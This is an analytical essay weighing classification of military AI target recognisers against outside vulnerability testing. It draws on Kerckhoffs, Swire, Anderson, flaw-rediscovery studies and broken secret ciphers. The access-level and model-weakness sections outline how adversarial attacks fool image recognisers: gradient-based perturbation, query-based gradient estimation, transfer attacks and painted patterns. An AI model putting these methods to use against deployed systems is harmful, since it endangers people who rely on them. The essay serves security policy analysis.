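# Classification versus outside scrutiny in finding vulnerabilities of military AI

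## What is kept secret about a military AI system, and who may test it?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise targets in video, sift intelligence and help drones navigate. US officials classify much of the information about these systems as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, which restricts it to people who have passed a background check and need it for their work. This is meant to stop enemies from studying a system and working out how to defeat it, but it also excludes most of the university researchers and independent security testers who find faults in civilian software and AI. Whether the protection is worth the lost scrutiny depends on which facts are secret and who can still examine the systems.

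### The parts of a target recogniser

A small reconnaissance drone might carry a target recogniser, a program that draws a box around each vehicle in the drone's camera pictures and labels it, for example as a "tank" or "bus". Its core is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic. Developers train the network by feeding it labelled pictures and adjusting the numbers in the chain until it produces the right labels. At least seven kinds of information about the recogniser can be kept secret, and officials can decide on each separately.

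| Information | What it consists of | What an enemy could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The type, number and order of the network's layers | Train a similar model to practise on |
| Weights | The numbers that training produced, often many millions | Run an exact copy and calculate which changes to a picture fool it |
| Training data | The labelled pictures | Look for vehicles, seasons or camouflage that the pictures leave out |
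| Sensor settings | Wavelengths, resolution, exposure, and any processing before the picture reaches the network | Choose paint or heat sources to suit this camera |
| Rules of use | Flying height, the score at which the drone reports a target, what a person must confirm | Work out how far a vehicle's score has to fall before the drone ignores it |
| Test results | Accuracy by vehicle, distance, light and weather | Move vehicles in the conditions where the recogniser does worst |
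| Known flaws | Faults that testers found and developers have not yet fixed | Use them directly |

Some items in the table are easier to keep secret than others. If the developer took the architecture from a published paper, classifying it hides only which architecture was chosen. The drone usually has to carry the weights over ground where an enemy may shoot it down, whereas the test results can stay on a server at home. Every item would help an honest tester for the same reason that it would help an enemy. For example, either of them would try snow first if they knew that the training pictures contained none.

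### Levels, grounds and guides

Presidents write nearly all American rules on classification. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which falls under a 1954 statute, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) defines three levels by the harm an official expects from disclosure: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The official must be able to identify or describe that damage. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify, the information stays unclassified.

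To be classified, information must also belong to the government, be produced by or for it, or be under its control. A vision model that a company sells to everybody therefore normally can't be classified, but a version that the company retrained for the Pentagon on military pictures could be. Basic research with no clear relation to national security is exempt, so academics can publish general work on how to fool image recognisers.

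Information must then fit one of the eight categories listed in section 1.4. A target recogniser could fall under category (a), which covers military plans, weapons systems or operations, or category (g), which covers "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, installations, infrastructures, projects, plans" and protection services that relate to national security. Under (g), an official may classify a description of a fault because it reveals a vulnerability.

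In section 1.7, Obama barred officials from classifying anything in order to "conceal violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error", or to prevent embarrassment. Both sections can apply to a bad test report. If trials showed that the recogniser labels missile launchers as buses at dusk, publishing the report would tell an enemy when to move launchers and embarrass the office that bought the recogniser. Because the ban depends on the official's purpose, an official who can describe how publication would help an enemy may classify the report, even though secrecy also spares the office embarrassment.

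People with authorised access may challenge a marking they think is improper and can appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies. Agencies must protect challengers from retribution. Outsiders cannot use that procedure and can only request release through the Freedom of Information Act or a declassification review, usually without knowing what the document contains.

Sections 1.4 and 1.7 of the order appear to still be in force. The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025), a manual for officials who classify information, relies on section 1.4 and repeats the ban in section 1.7 almost word for word. The Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees classification across the government, submitted its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) under the same order in August 2025.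 In September 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute still referred readers to the order as the governing text.

Most people who mark documents never weigh these grounds themselves. They make derivative decisions, in which they carry over a marking from an existing document or look it up in a security classification guide. In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, agencies reported 49 million derivative decisions and 58,501 original ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. That ratio, about 840 to one, is a rough guide at best, because the agencies' data were so poor that the oversight office stopped reporting the counts.

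A programme's classification guide determines what outsiders may know. The Department of Defense requires officials to issue guides for the classified elements of each system, plan, programme, project or mission. For each element, a guide states the classification level, the reason for it and how long it lasts, normally no more than 25 years. Those who write the guide consider, among other things, performance, technological lead time, the element of surprise, and vulnerabilities and weaknesses. A guide for the drone might leave the camera's manufacturer unclassified but mark the recogniser's detection range Confidential and its error rates Secret.

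Officials may also classify a compilation of facts that are individually harmless. The drone's flying height, its camera's resolution and the smallest object the recogniser can label might each be public, but together they could reveal the size of decoy that would work.

Officials must review each classification guide at least every five years, and sooner if the system changes significantly. Developers who retrain a recogniser every month would produce about sixty versions between scheduled reviews. Test results that needed protection for the first version may describe faults that later versions no longer have, or existing markings may not cover new faults.

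The Department of Defense does not authorise public release of the guides, even unclassified ones, because a collection of unclassified entries may reveal what is critical. An outside researcher therefore cannot look up which facts about the recogniser are secret. Access is improving in some parts of the government. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, has put its consolidated guide on a searchable portal for its own staff, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026).

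According to The IT Law Wiki, a person generally needs a finding of eligibility (usually called a clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know before seeing classified information. A professor with a Top Secret clearance therefore has no right to inspect the recogniser unless someone responsible for the information accepts that her work requires it. Agencies can waive the need-to-know requirement for historical researchers and some former senior officials. This exception does not cover security researchers, so a programme largely chooses who can test its system.

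Controlled unclassified information sits below the three classification levels. Agencies must protect it under a separate executive order, although its release would not meet the test for classification. A contractor may handle it without a clearance but may not freely publish it. The category could soon restrict outside critics more, because in July 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for broad authority to withhold such material from release under public-access laws, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*.

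Officials can also stop publishing information. In *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, Vincent (2026) reported that the Defense Department had renamed its Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office and cut the leadership page of the office's website to two names. Spokespersons would not confirm who directs the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI software for combining intelligence and supporting commanders. Outsiders therefore cannot find out who is responsible for the program's errors, even though these omissions hide no design details.

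### The 2026 classification pilot

Pentagon leaders think the marking process works badly. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reported that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot on October 5, 2026, in which AI will help manage classification. In his memo, Feinberg blamed "dysfunction" in the old procedures for incorrect markings that trap data in separate compartments, slow innovation and delay the release of information to the public. In a notice to industry that August, officials had complained of outdated documentation, high error rates, frequent over-classification and a paper backlog of roughly 140 million pages.

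The small-scale pilot is to begin within six months with a set of Air Force tools called the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME). If it succeeds, ACME will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions, which until now only designated officials could make. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Lawrence that the complaint about over-classification was justified. Wallin also warned that an automated system could spread mistakes faster, and that an enemy might piece together a secret from many separate releases. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the President and Congress on secrecy, discussed a briefing on ACME in November, according to a post on its blog, *PIDB Executive Session Held on November 10, 2026* (brogers, 2026).

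The pilot probably makes only a small difference to outside testing. Fewer wrong markings would let uncleared researchers read more documents, but a correctly marked report on the recogniser's failures would stay secret under category (g), however quickly the software processed it.

### Software flaws and model weaknesses

Two kinds of fault can defeat the recogniser. The first is a software flaw, an error in code or configuration that lets an attacker break in or take control. Suppose the drone sends compressed video to a ground station, and the program that unpacks it does not check the length of each frame. An attacker who can inject an oversized frame into the radio link could overwrite part of the station's memory and run commands there. Such flaws are usually fixed with a patch. Here, a programmer would add the missing check, and a tester would confirm that the same frame no longer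 does harm.

A model weakness is a tendency of the trained network to give wrong outputs on inputs that an enemy can arrange. It can exist even when every line of code is correct. For example, an enemy could paint a pattern on the roof of a tank so that the network labels the tank a bus, even though the camera recorded the pattern accurately. The attacker can do this without access to the computer, by controlling something that the camera will see.

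Repair is also harder because no single line of code is wrong. Developers may have to collect pictures of painted tanks, retrain the network and repeat the tests, since the new weights may do worse on vehicles that the old ones got right. Even then, they have shown only that the network works on the patterns they tried. They can't test every pattern that could be painted on a roof, whereas the patch for the video program closes a route that a tester can describe exactly.

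People who are good at finding one kind of fault are often not the ones who find the other. Breaking into a ground station requires knowledge of memory, networks and radio protocols. Fooling the neural network requires knowledge of machine learning and, when the object it sees is a real tank, of paint, heat and light.

### Who could do the testing

The developer has the most access to the system. Its engineers have the code, weights and data and can test every version, but they face a deadline and tend to check the cases they had in mind when they built it. Government testers, who have the next most access, hold clearances and can fly the drone over a range against real vehicles. Their access to its internals depends partly on the contract, which may not entitle the government to a commercial supplier's training data.

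Cleared outsiders are academics, laboratory staff or specialist firms who hold clearances and examine a classified design but are not free to publish what they find. Some work as a red team, a group authorised to attack a system as an enemy would. SABER, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, applies that method to battlefield AI. A vetted crowd is a larger group whose members pass checks on their identity and background, usually without getting a clearance. They test whatever the Pentagon is willing to expose to them, sometimes for a bug bounty, a payment for each valid flaw. The last group is the public, which includes graduate students, journalists and foreign researchers who may never tell the Pentagon what they found.

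Looking further outside the programme gives a larger pool of talented testers, but each of them is generally allowed to see less. Access doesn't always follow this pattern, though. A programme could let a vetted outsider repeatedly submit images to its recogniser while refusing to give a government tester the model's weights.

### Four levels of access

Researchers who attack AI models describe a tester by what the tester knows and can do. The recogniser is a function *f* with weights *θ* that gives a picture *x* a score *f*(*x*; *θ*) for "tank".

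A white-box tester knows the full model, both *f* and *θ*, and so can calculate the gradient, which gives how fast and in which direction the score changes as each pixel changes. The tester can then alter the picture step by step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. White-box testing is close in spirit to Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

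A gray-box tester has partial knowledge, such as the architecture and a description of the training data, but not the weights. A black-box tester knows nothing about the system's internals and can only submit pictures and read the outputs. This tester cannot compute the gradient directly but can estimate it from queries. The crudest method is to query the original picture, then change one pixel at a time and query again. A grey-scale picture of 640 by 480 pixels has 307,200 values, so a single estimate of the gradient takes 307,201 queries. Better methods need far fewer, but a limit on queries, or an output that shows only the label without the score, still slows the work.

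In the hidden-box case, the tester doesn't know the system's inner workings and cannot query it. The tester might try a transfer attack, which involves training a substitute recogniser on public photographs of tanks, finding a pattern that fools the substitute, and trying that pattern on the real drone in the hope that it works there too.

The same four labels also describe an enemy's level of access, which can change suddenly. An army that has only watched the drone from the ground is at the hidden-box level. If it recovers a drone intact and can read its memory, it has the model's weights.

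## When does opening a design help defenders more than attackers?

Long before they had drones, armies had to plan for the enemy capturing their secrets, which in the nineteenth century often included ciphers. A cipher scrambles a message using a general method and a key, which is a short secret, such as a word, that the sender and receiver share. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for a military cipher in his article *La Cryptographie Militaire*. The second, as quoted in Gantmann and Akhawe's *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, is that the system "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands".

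Kerckhoffs's practical reason was that the French army used a code dictionary, which the enemy might capture in any engagement if many officers carried copies. He also thought that secrecy hid the weaknesses of bad ciphers from the people who relied on them. During the Russo-Turkish War, he wrote, an enciphered dispatch reached the French war ministry while the official in charge of ciphers was away. The minister asked a staff officer to try to decipher it without the key, and the officer succeeded within a few hours.

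Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later shortened the rule to "the enemy knows the system", according to Petitcolas (2023) in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*. Designers who follow the rule assume that the enemy has the design, but they don't have to publish it. Shannon's own work on ciphers began as a 1945 report marked Confidential, according to Diffie (2015) in *Preface to Claude Shannon's A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography*. Kerckhoffs went further towards openness, since he wanted methods that military schools could teach publicly and neighbouring countries could copy. But he was describing ciphers that already met his requirements, and neither man claimed that publishing a weak system is harmless.

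Kerckhoffs's third requirement, that users can change the key at will, matters as much for a target recogniser. Petitcolas generalises the two requirements into advice to keep secrets few and easy to replace. A cipher clerk who loses a key can switch to a new one. If an enemy reads a recogniser's weights, the developers have to retrain the network and reload every drone, and the new network may still share weaknesses with the old one. If the secret is the camera's wavelength, they need new cameras. A recogniser therefore has no obvious equivalent of a key, so Kerckhoffs's principle is more a goal for its designers than a reason to publish what they have built.

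Publishing can measurably help attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared attacks on software flaws that were publicly disclosed in full with attacks on flaws whose disclosure was limited. After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets, and the risk of a first attack was higher. A description of a flaw helps an attacker more directly than a design does, so publishing a design probably does less harm at first.

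### Swire's conditions

Peter Swire, then a law professor at Ohio State University, tried to explain why programmers and soldiers give opposite advice about secrecy. Open-source programmers expect disclosure to lead to repairs, and they think attackers will learn little from it that they couldn't work out themselves. Military planners expect the enemy to learn a great deal and disclosure to barely improve the defence. In 2004 Swire placed both cases in a two-by-two matrix that separates how much disclosure helps attackers from how much it helps defenders. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* outlines the matrix. A target recogniser is a hard case because disclosure could help both sides a lot.

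Whether opening a design helps defenders more than attackers depends on the kind of attack. Swire's early draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), distinguished first-time attacks from repeated ones, and considered how much attackers learn from each attempt and whether they share it with one another. Swire's 2004 model also considers whether defenders can change the defence between attacks. Swire rated these variables as high or low without giving them numerical values, according to *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004).

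An ambush scores low on nearly all of these factors, so secrecy is clearly the right policy for it. Suppose a platoon hides beside a road to attack one convoy. The convoy's commander cannot practice against the ambush first, and whatever the survivors learn comes too late to help them. If the platoon published its plan, a retired officer might suggest a better position, but the convoy would take another road.

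A recogniser on several thousand drones is closer to mass-produced software. Every flight gives the enemy another chance to see which vehicles the drones attack and which they pass over. Tank crews can share their observations, and their government can pass the results to its allies. If each flight had a hypothetical 2% chance of revealing a particular weakness, and the enemy's units pooled their observations, the chance that the weakness was still unknown after 100 flights would be 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13%. If 100 crews each watched one flight without sharing what they saw, only about two of them would know of the weakness.

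How long secrecy lasts depends on whether the enemy can see results, as well as on the number of drones. According to Shostack + Friends Blog, Swire thought that secrecy helps a great deal in surveillance. A crew that paints its tank and then escapes a missile has some evidence that the paint worked, but if the drone only sends pictures home, the crew may never find out. Secrecy should therefore last longer for a reconnaissance drone than for one that attacks what it recognises, even if both carry the same network.

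The security researcher Dave Aitel objected to Swire's distinction between first and later attacks. In *Security & Obscurity* (2004), he argued that an attacker who owns a program can run it as often as necessary, and so never needs a second copy. Swire replied that attackers sometimes can't reach the software repeatedly, for example when it runs on somebody else's machine. Both points apply to the drone. The enemy gets one observation per flight while the drone stays in its owner's hands. Once the enemy captures a working copy, it can show the recogniser as many pictures as it likes in a laboratory, without the owner knowing.

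Being able to change the defence helps whether the design is secret or open. If a programme can retrain and reload its drones every week, the enemy's observations soon become outdated, so secrecy stays valuable for longer. The same programme could also act quickly on outsiders' reports. If the drones keep the same software for ten years, secrecy gradually loses its value, but nobody can use outsiders' reports to fix the drones either. Openness therefore does not automatically become the better choice as secrets leak.

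Swire's model covers only the security reasons for secrecy. He treated competitive reasons separately in a 2006 follow-up, according to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*. For example, a contractor might withhold a recogniser's architecture because a rival could copy it, even if seeing it would not help the enemy.

### Anderson's equivalence argument

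Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge University, used statistics to argue in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that under ideal conditions, a system is equally secure whether it is open or closed. Under those conditions, opening the system helps attackers and defenders find flaws by the same factor.

The argument uses reliability growth theory, which describes how failures become rarer as testers remove errors. A large program contains some errors that a random test triggers every ten minutes and others that it triggers once in a million hours. Testers meet the frequent ones first, so their progress slows down. Over a wide range of testing times, the remaining failure rate *E* is roughly

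*E* ≈ *K* / *t*

where *t* is the time spent on testing so far and *K* depends on the quality of the original code. Doubling the testing time halves the failure rate.

Suppose hiding the source code makes every flaw λ times harder to find. If the defenders test with the code and only the attacker lacks it, the attacker finds flaws at the rate *K*/(λ*t*), so secrecy cuts the attacker's rate by a factor of λ. If the defenders lack the code too, their *t* hours of testing accomplish only as much as *t*/λ hours with it, and they leave behind a failure rate λ times as high. The attacker is also slowed by a factor of λ, so the attacker's rate is again *K*/*t*, the same as if everyone had the code.

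For example, if λ is 5, a flaw that used to take 10 minutes to find now takes 50. Testers remove fewer flaws in a given time, but an attacker needs five times as long to find any that remain. Anderson cites an estimate that λ lies between 3 and 5 for mature systems.

In a fuller version, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson compares the result to the theorem that all well-behaved auctions raise the same revenue. In practice, small differences in auction rules meant that some governments earned a great deal from selling radio spectrum and others earned very little. The theorem is useful because it shows which conditions matter. Anderson's result requires many flaws that are statistically independent and alike, testers who find them at random, and developers who fix each one as soon as somebody finds it.

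A classified programme doesn't meet those conditions at first, because its own testers can see the design and the enemy can't. Anderson's formula gives a rough break-even point for publishing the design. If insiders test for *t*₁ hours, the enemy finds flaws at the rate *K*/(λ*t*₁). If the programme publishes and total testing rises to *t*₂ hours, the enemy's rate is *K*/*t*₂. Publishing is better only if *t*₂ is more than λ times *t*₁. With λ at 5 and 2,000 hours of inside testing, outsiders would have to bring the total above 10,000 useful hours. If the enemy obtains the design by capture or espionage, λ falls to 1, and publishing is better if it adds any useful testing.

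Outsiders may not put in those hours. Anderson doubts that volunteers would study an obscure device driver as closely as an enemy government might, because testing is boring and people mostly fix what irritates them. Hundreds of machine learning students could study a published recogniser while nobody reads the code for the drone's radio.

On the other hand, some hours of testing are much more productive than others. After one person has tested a program until it seems very reliable, a second person may quickly find several errors. Anderson also reports that evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than hostile outsiders. After Sky-TV encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany who could no longer watch it legally worked hard to break the encryption. These observations favour adding testers with different habits and motives,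 but they don't show that all of those testers must come from the public.

The equivalence also fails when flaws resemble each other. For about 20 years, banks protected cash-machine PINs with special processors whose design few people outside the payment industry had examined. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. Others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Two decades without a known attack had been poor evidence that the processors were strong. But the bankers could fairly say that obscurity had protected them for two decades, and that publication ended this protection before they had a replacement.

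*K*/*t* describes a system after long testing, but developers who keep adding code keep adding new flaws. A recogniser retrained every month may never reach the state that *K*/*t* describes. Repairs can also lag far behind discovery. Anderson cites a finding that IBM fixed errors in its mainframe operating systems only the eighth time somebody reported them.

### Sparse and dense flaws

The benefit of finding a flaw also depends on how many others there are. If a ground station's serious software flaws are sparse, say ten in total, and testers remove eight, an attacker has a much harder job. If the flaws are dense, say a million, removing a thousand makes almost no difference, because the attacker can use one of the others.

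In Anderson's extreme example of the dense case, a system has a million flaws, and a tester would need a billion hours on average to find any particular one. With so many flaws, an attacker finds one after about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours, a thousand times as long, finds about 1,000 flaws. That is 0.1% of the total, so the chance that the defender has found the attacker's flaw is about one in a thousand.

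Anderson reports that the security researcher Eric Rescorla concluded from this that finding and publishing flaws may do more harm than good if the flaws are dense and unrelated. A patch makes the updated systems hardly any safer, while its announcement makes unpatched systems trivial to attack. Rescorla also examined databases of real flaws and found that discovery reduced the number remaining very slowly, if at all.

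Model weaknesses are probably denser than software flaws, given how many patterns an enemy could paint. But counting patterns may exaggerate the problem. If a thousand patterns all work because the network relies too heavily on the outline of a tank's turret, testers who identify that cause could help developers defeat most of the patterns at once by retraining the network to use other features.

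### How often two parties find the same flaw

When defenders and attackers tend to find the same flaws, a repair is likely to remove one that the enemy could have used. Otherwise, defenders can fix many flaws and still leave the enemy with nearly all the ones it has found. Two research teams estimated this overlap for ordinary software in 2017.

RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, from 2002 to 2016. Each relied on a flaw for which the vendor had released no fix when the collection's owners found it. RAND measured the share of these flaws that outsiders later discovered and disclosed. The median share was 5.76% over a year and 0.87% over 90 days. Over the full 14 years, the share was 40%. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, but a quarter lasted no more than about a year and a half.

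Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) got a higher figure in *Taking Stock*. They used 2,679 records of flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They counted a rediscovery when someone reported a flaw that a separate party had already reported. This happened to 12.7% of the flaws overall. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android, but only 3.5% (two flaws out of 57) for OpenSSL.

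These figures correct those in the first version, published that July, which relied on labels in Chrome's database that marked some reports as duplicates. Herr and Schneier (2017) explained in *What You See Is What You Get* that Google's automatic testing system had generated many of the duplicates, and that others were repeat reports from one person. After the researchers checked the records by hand, the rates for Chrome and Firefox each fell by about three percentage points.

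RAND measured how often flaws held by one skilled private group also became public, while Herr and colleagues measured overlap among people who were all reporting to the same vendor, often with similar tools and for similar rewards. RAND suggests that its rate was low because groups that build exploits look for different flaws and use different methods from people who report them. For example, automatic tools that feed a program random data tend to find different flaws from an expert who reads the code. RAND's data may therefore be a better guide to the contest between a foreign intelligence agency and public testers, but the collection is small and other researchers can't check it.

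The higher estimate could still be too low. Herr and colleagues could count a second report only if it arrived before the flaw became public, and people have little reason to report a flaw that is already public. Vendors also keep incomplete records. Two teams independently found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL credited only one of them. Less serious flaws may be rediscovered more often. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, told the researchers that its testers rediscovered 16.9% of flaws in the most severe category and 28.1% in the second most severe.

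RAND also compared open and closed source code and found no statistically significant difference in how long flaws survived. The sample was too small to rule out a difference, but the result does not support the idea that hidden flaws survive for a much shorter time in published code.

Both datasets end by 2017, so they don't reflect the AI tools that now search code for flaws. If attackers and defenders use similar tools, the overlap between the flaws they find is probably higher today. The two teams also didn't study model weaknesses, where the overlap may be higher or lower than it is for software flaws.

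### A worked example with invented numbers

A small calculation shows how these considerations interact. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a drone system has 100 flaws. The enemy has a chance *a* of finding each one, the defenders have a chance *d*, and the repair rate *f* is the share of the defenders' finds that they fix before the enemy can use them. The chance that the defenders both find and fix a given flaw is *d* × *f*. If the two sides search independently, the number of flaws the enemy can use is

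100 × *a* × (1 − *d* × *f*)

Under plain secrecy, let *a* be 0.05 and *d* be 0.3. Publishing the design raises the enemy's *a* to 0.15 and the defenders' *d* to 0.8. Under cleared review, outside experts with clearances raise *d* to 0.5, while *a* stays at 0.05 because the enemy learns nothing new. The table also includes the case where the enemy already knows much of an officially secret design, so *a* is 0.12.

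| Usable flaws at a repair rate of | 0% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 5 | 4.25 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Cleared review | 5 | 3.75 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Open | 15 | 9 | 5.4 | 3 |
| Secret, but the enemy knows much of the design | 12 | 10.2 | 9.12 | 8.4 |
| Cleared review, but the enemy knows much of the design | 12 | 9 | 7.2 | 6 |

Openness beats plain secrecy only when 15 − 12*f* is smaller than 5 − 1.5*f*, which requires a repair rate above about 95%. The public finds 80 of the 100 flaws, but the enemy starts with three times as many as under secrecy, so nearly every repair has to arrive in time. Real repair rates may well be lower.

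If the enemy already knows much of the design, the comparison is with 12 − 3.6*f*, and openness is the better choice above a repair rate of about 36%. The enemy learns little from publication in this case, so the extra testers don't have to achieve as much to justify it. A programme that overestimates how well it has kept its secrets will therefore reject outside testing too readily.

Cleared review beats plain secrecy at every repair rate above zero, because it adds testers without helping the enemy. With these numbers, it also beats openness at every repair rate, as long as the design stays secret. If the enemy knows much of the design, openness does better than cleared review once the repair rate passes 50%. The advantage of cleared review also depends on the experts leaking nothing and finding noticeably more flaws than the insiders did. If the experts found only the same 30 flaws, the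 programme would gain nothing by clearing the experts.

The formula also assumes that defenders are as likely to find the flaws the enemy finds as any others. In reality, both sides may find the easy ones. Moderate overlap slightly strengthens the case for openness. If defenders find 50% of the flaws the enemy finds under secrecy and 90% after publication, the required repair rate *f* falls from 95% to about 91%. Complete overlap removes the case for openness, because insiders already find every flaw the enemy would find. That leaves 5 × (1 − *f*) usable flaws under secrecy and 15 × (1 − *f*) after publication, so secrecy leaves fewer unless repairs are perfect, in which case neither leaves any.

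The opposite error is to assume that the public will find what a skilled enemy finds. Outsiders disclosed only about 6% of the flaws in RAND's collection within a year. If public testers found the enemy's flaws at that rate instead of the example's 80%, opening the design would help attackers more than defenders at every repair rate, even if the enemy already knew much of the design. The 80% is therefore the assumption in the calculation that most favours openness, and a programme would need evidence for it before publishing its design.

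A count of usable flaws can be misleading when the enemy needs only one. If all repairs are made and the original secret stays intact, the enemy has a 95% chance of finding at least one usable flaw in the open system, 97% in the secret one and 92% under cleared review. If the system had started with 10 flaws, the chances would be about 26%, 30% and 22%. The choice of testers makes more difference when flaws are sparse. When there are many, it may be more useful to design the drone so that one wrong label cannot defeat it, for example by checking the camera's result against a second kind of sensor.

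## What does the record of open cryptographic review show?

Publishing a design is useful only if outsiders find the flaws that an enemy would find. Cryptography has the longest record on that question, because designers have published some ciphers and hidden others since the 1970s. Its failures are also easy to compare by effective key length, which is the number of bits an attacker still has to guess after using any flaw that rules out keys. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all.

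### Secret ciphers in phones and radios

Outsiders have recovered several secret ciphers whose effective keys turned out to be much shorter than the advertised ones.

| Cipher | Advertised key | Effective key | Keys to try | Year outsiders published the weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEA-1 (mobile data) | 64 bits | 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 2021 |
| TEA1 (TETRA radio) | 80 bits | 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 2023 |
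| One version of TETRA's end-to-end encryption | 128 bits | 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 2025 |

The European telecommunications standards body, ETSI, designed GEA-1 in 1998 to encrypt data between phones and the mobile network. It gave the design only to manufacturers who promised to keep it confidential. Beierle and colleagues got a copy from an anonymous source and published their analysis in 2021, in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2*. The cipher loads its key into three registers, which are short rows of bits. Two of these hold 64 bits in total, which should allow 2⁶⁴ starting states, but the loading procedure allows only 2⁴⁰. An attacker can try all of those and look up the third register's state in a table prepared beforehand.

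The researchers generated about a million random variants of GEA-1's design and found none nearly as weak, which suggested that somebody had weakened the cipher on purpose. ETSI then told journalists that the designers had followed export rules limiting the cipher's strength. Phone makers were supposed to stop including GEA-1 in phones from 2013, but the researchers found it in models released as late as 2018.

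TETRA is a radio standard for police, armed forces and utilities. ETSI published most of the standard in the 1990s but kept its ciphers secret. Three researchers at Midnight Blue, a Dutch security firm, broke into a Motorola radio, extracted the ciphers and described them in *All Cops Are Broadcasting* (2023). One of the ciphers, TEA1, is the version for commercial users and for many forces outside Europe, and had been on the market for about 25 years. It shrinks its 80-bit key to 32 bits before using it, so an ordinary computer can try every possible key in minutes.

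Midnight Blue also found that an attacker can forge the time signal TETRA radios rely on, which can expose messages no matter which cipher the radio uses. The published part of the standard describes how the radios use that signal, so anyone could have looked for the flaw, but publication had not attracted enough careful readers to find it.

Users who need more protection can add a second layer, end-to-end encryption, which an industry association designed and also kept secret. ETSI recommended this layer after the TEA1 findings. It uses the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a respected public cipher, but in August 2025 Midnight Blue reported that in one version the secret procedure around AES cuts the key from 128 bits to 56. The researchers couldn't establish which customers had bought this version or whether those customers knew about the shorter key.

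ETSI changed its policy in late 2023 and decided to publish all the ciphers for the radio link, including three new ones.

These cases show that secrecy can hide a known weakness from the people who depend on a product. A defence ministry that buys a target recogniser without the right to inspect its training data is in a similar position. The cases don't show that closed reviewers overlook mistakes, since GEA-1's designers knew it was weak and TEA1's very probably did too.

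MIFARE Classic is a better test of honest mistakes, because nobody has shown that the flaws in its cipher were deliberate. Its makers introduced the contactless card in 1994, and many cities adopted it for public transport. Researchers recovered the secret cipher in 2007 and 2008, partly by photographing the chip's circuits layer by layer. In *Dismantling MIFARE Classic*, Garcia and colleagues (2008) then exploited flaws in the cipher's structure to recover a key in under a second after one or two exchanges with a card reader.

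The public record probably exaggerates how often secret ciphers fail, because it leaves out ciphers that outsiders never recover. Some secret designs also withstand outside scrutiny. Midnight Blue extracted TEA2, the version for European police and armed forces, from the same radio and found no comparable shortening of the key.

### Two public contests

In January 1997, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers anywhere to propose a new standard cipher and attack one another's proposals. It accepted 15 candidates. Cryptographers in the audience worked out an attack on Deutsche Telekom's entry, MAGENTA, at the conference where its designers presented it. NIST chose Rijndael, by two Belgian cryptographers, in 2000 and adopted it as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) the next year. In 2003, the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign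 codes and protects American ones, approved AES with the longer keys for Top Secret information.

NIST began another contest in 2016 to find "post-quantum" replacements for RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Much of today's encryption relies on these systems, and a large quantum computer could break both. Researchers broke two prominent candidates in 2022.

Rainbow, a method for digital signatures, had reached the final round when Beullens (2022), in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, recovered a secret key for its smallest version in 53 hours on average. SIKE, a method for agreeing on a key, was still under consideration when Castryck and Decru published *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* in July 2022. They used a 1997 theorem to break SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core.

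Rainbow had been public for 17 years and the method behind SIKE for 11, so going unbroken for years in public was weak evidence that a design was secure. NIST's contest gave researchers a reason to look harder. It also limited the damage from the breaks, since NIST had standardised neither design. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE on some web traffic in 2019, but they combined it with an elliptic-curve method so that an attacker would have to break both.

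The NSA based its list of quantum-resistant algorithms for networks that carry classified data on NIST's choices from the contest, according to Wash100's *NSA Issues Advisory on Future Quantum-Resistant Algorithm Requirements; Rob Joyce Quoted*. The agency has a large staff of cryptographers, but it still accepted designs that foreigners had helped to create and had spent years trying to break.

### What closed experts knew first

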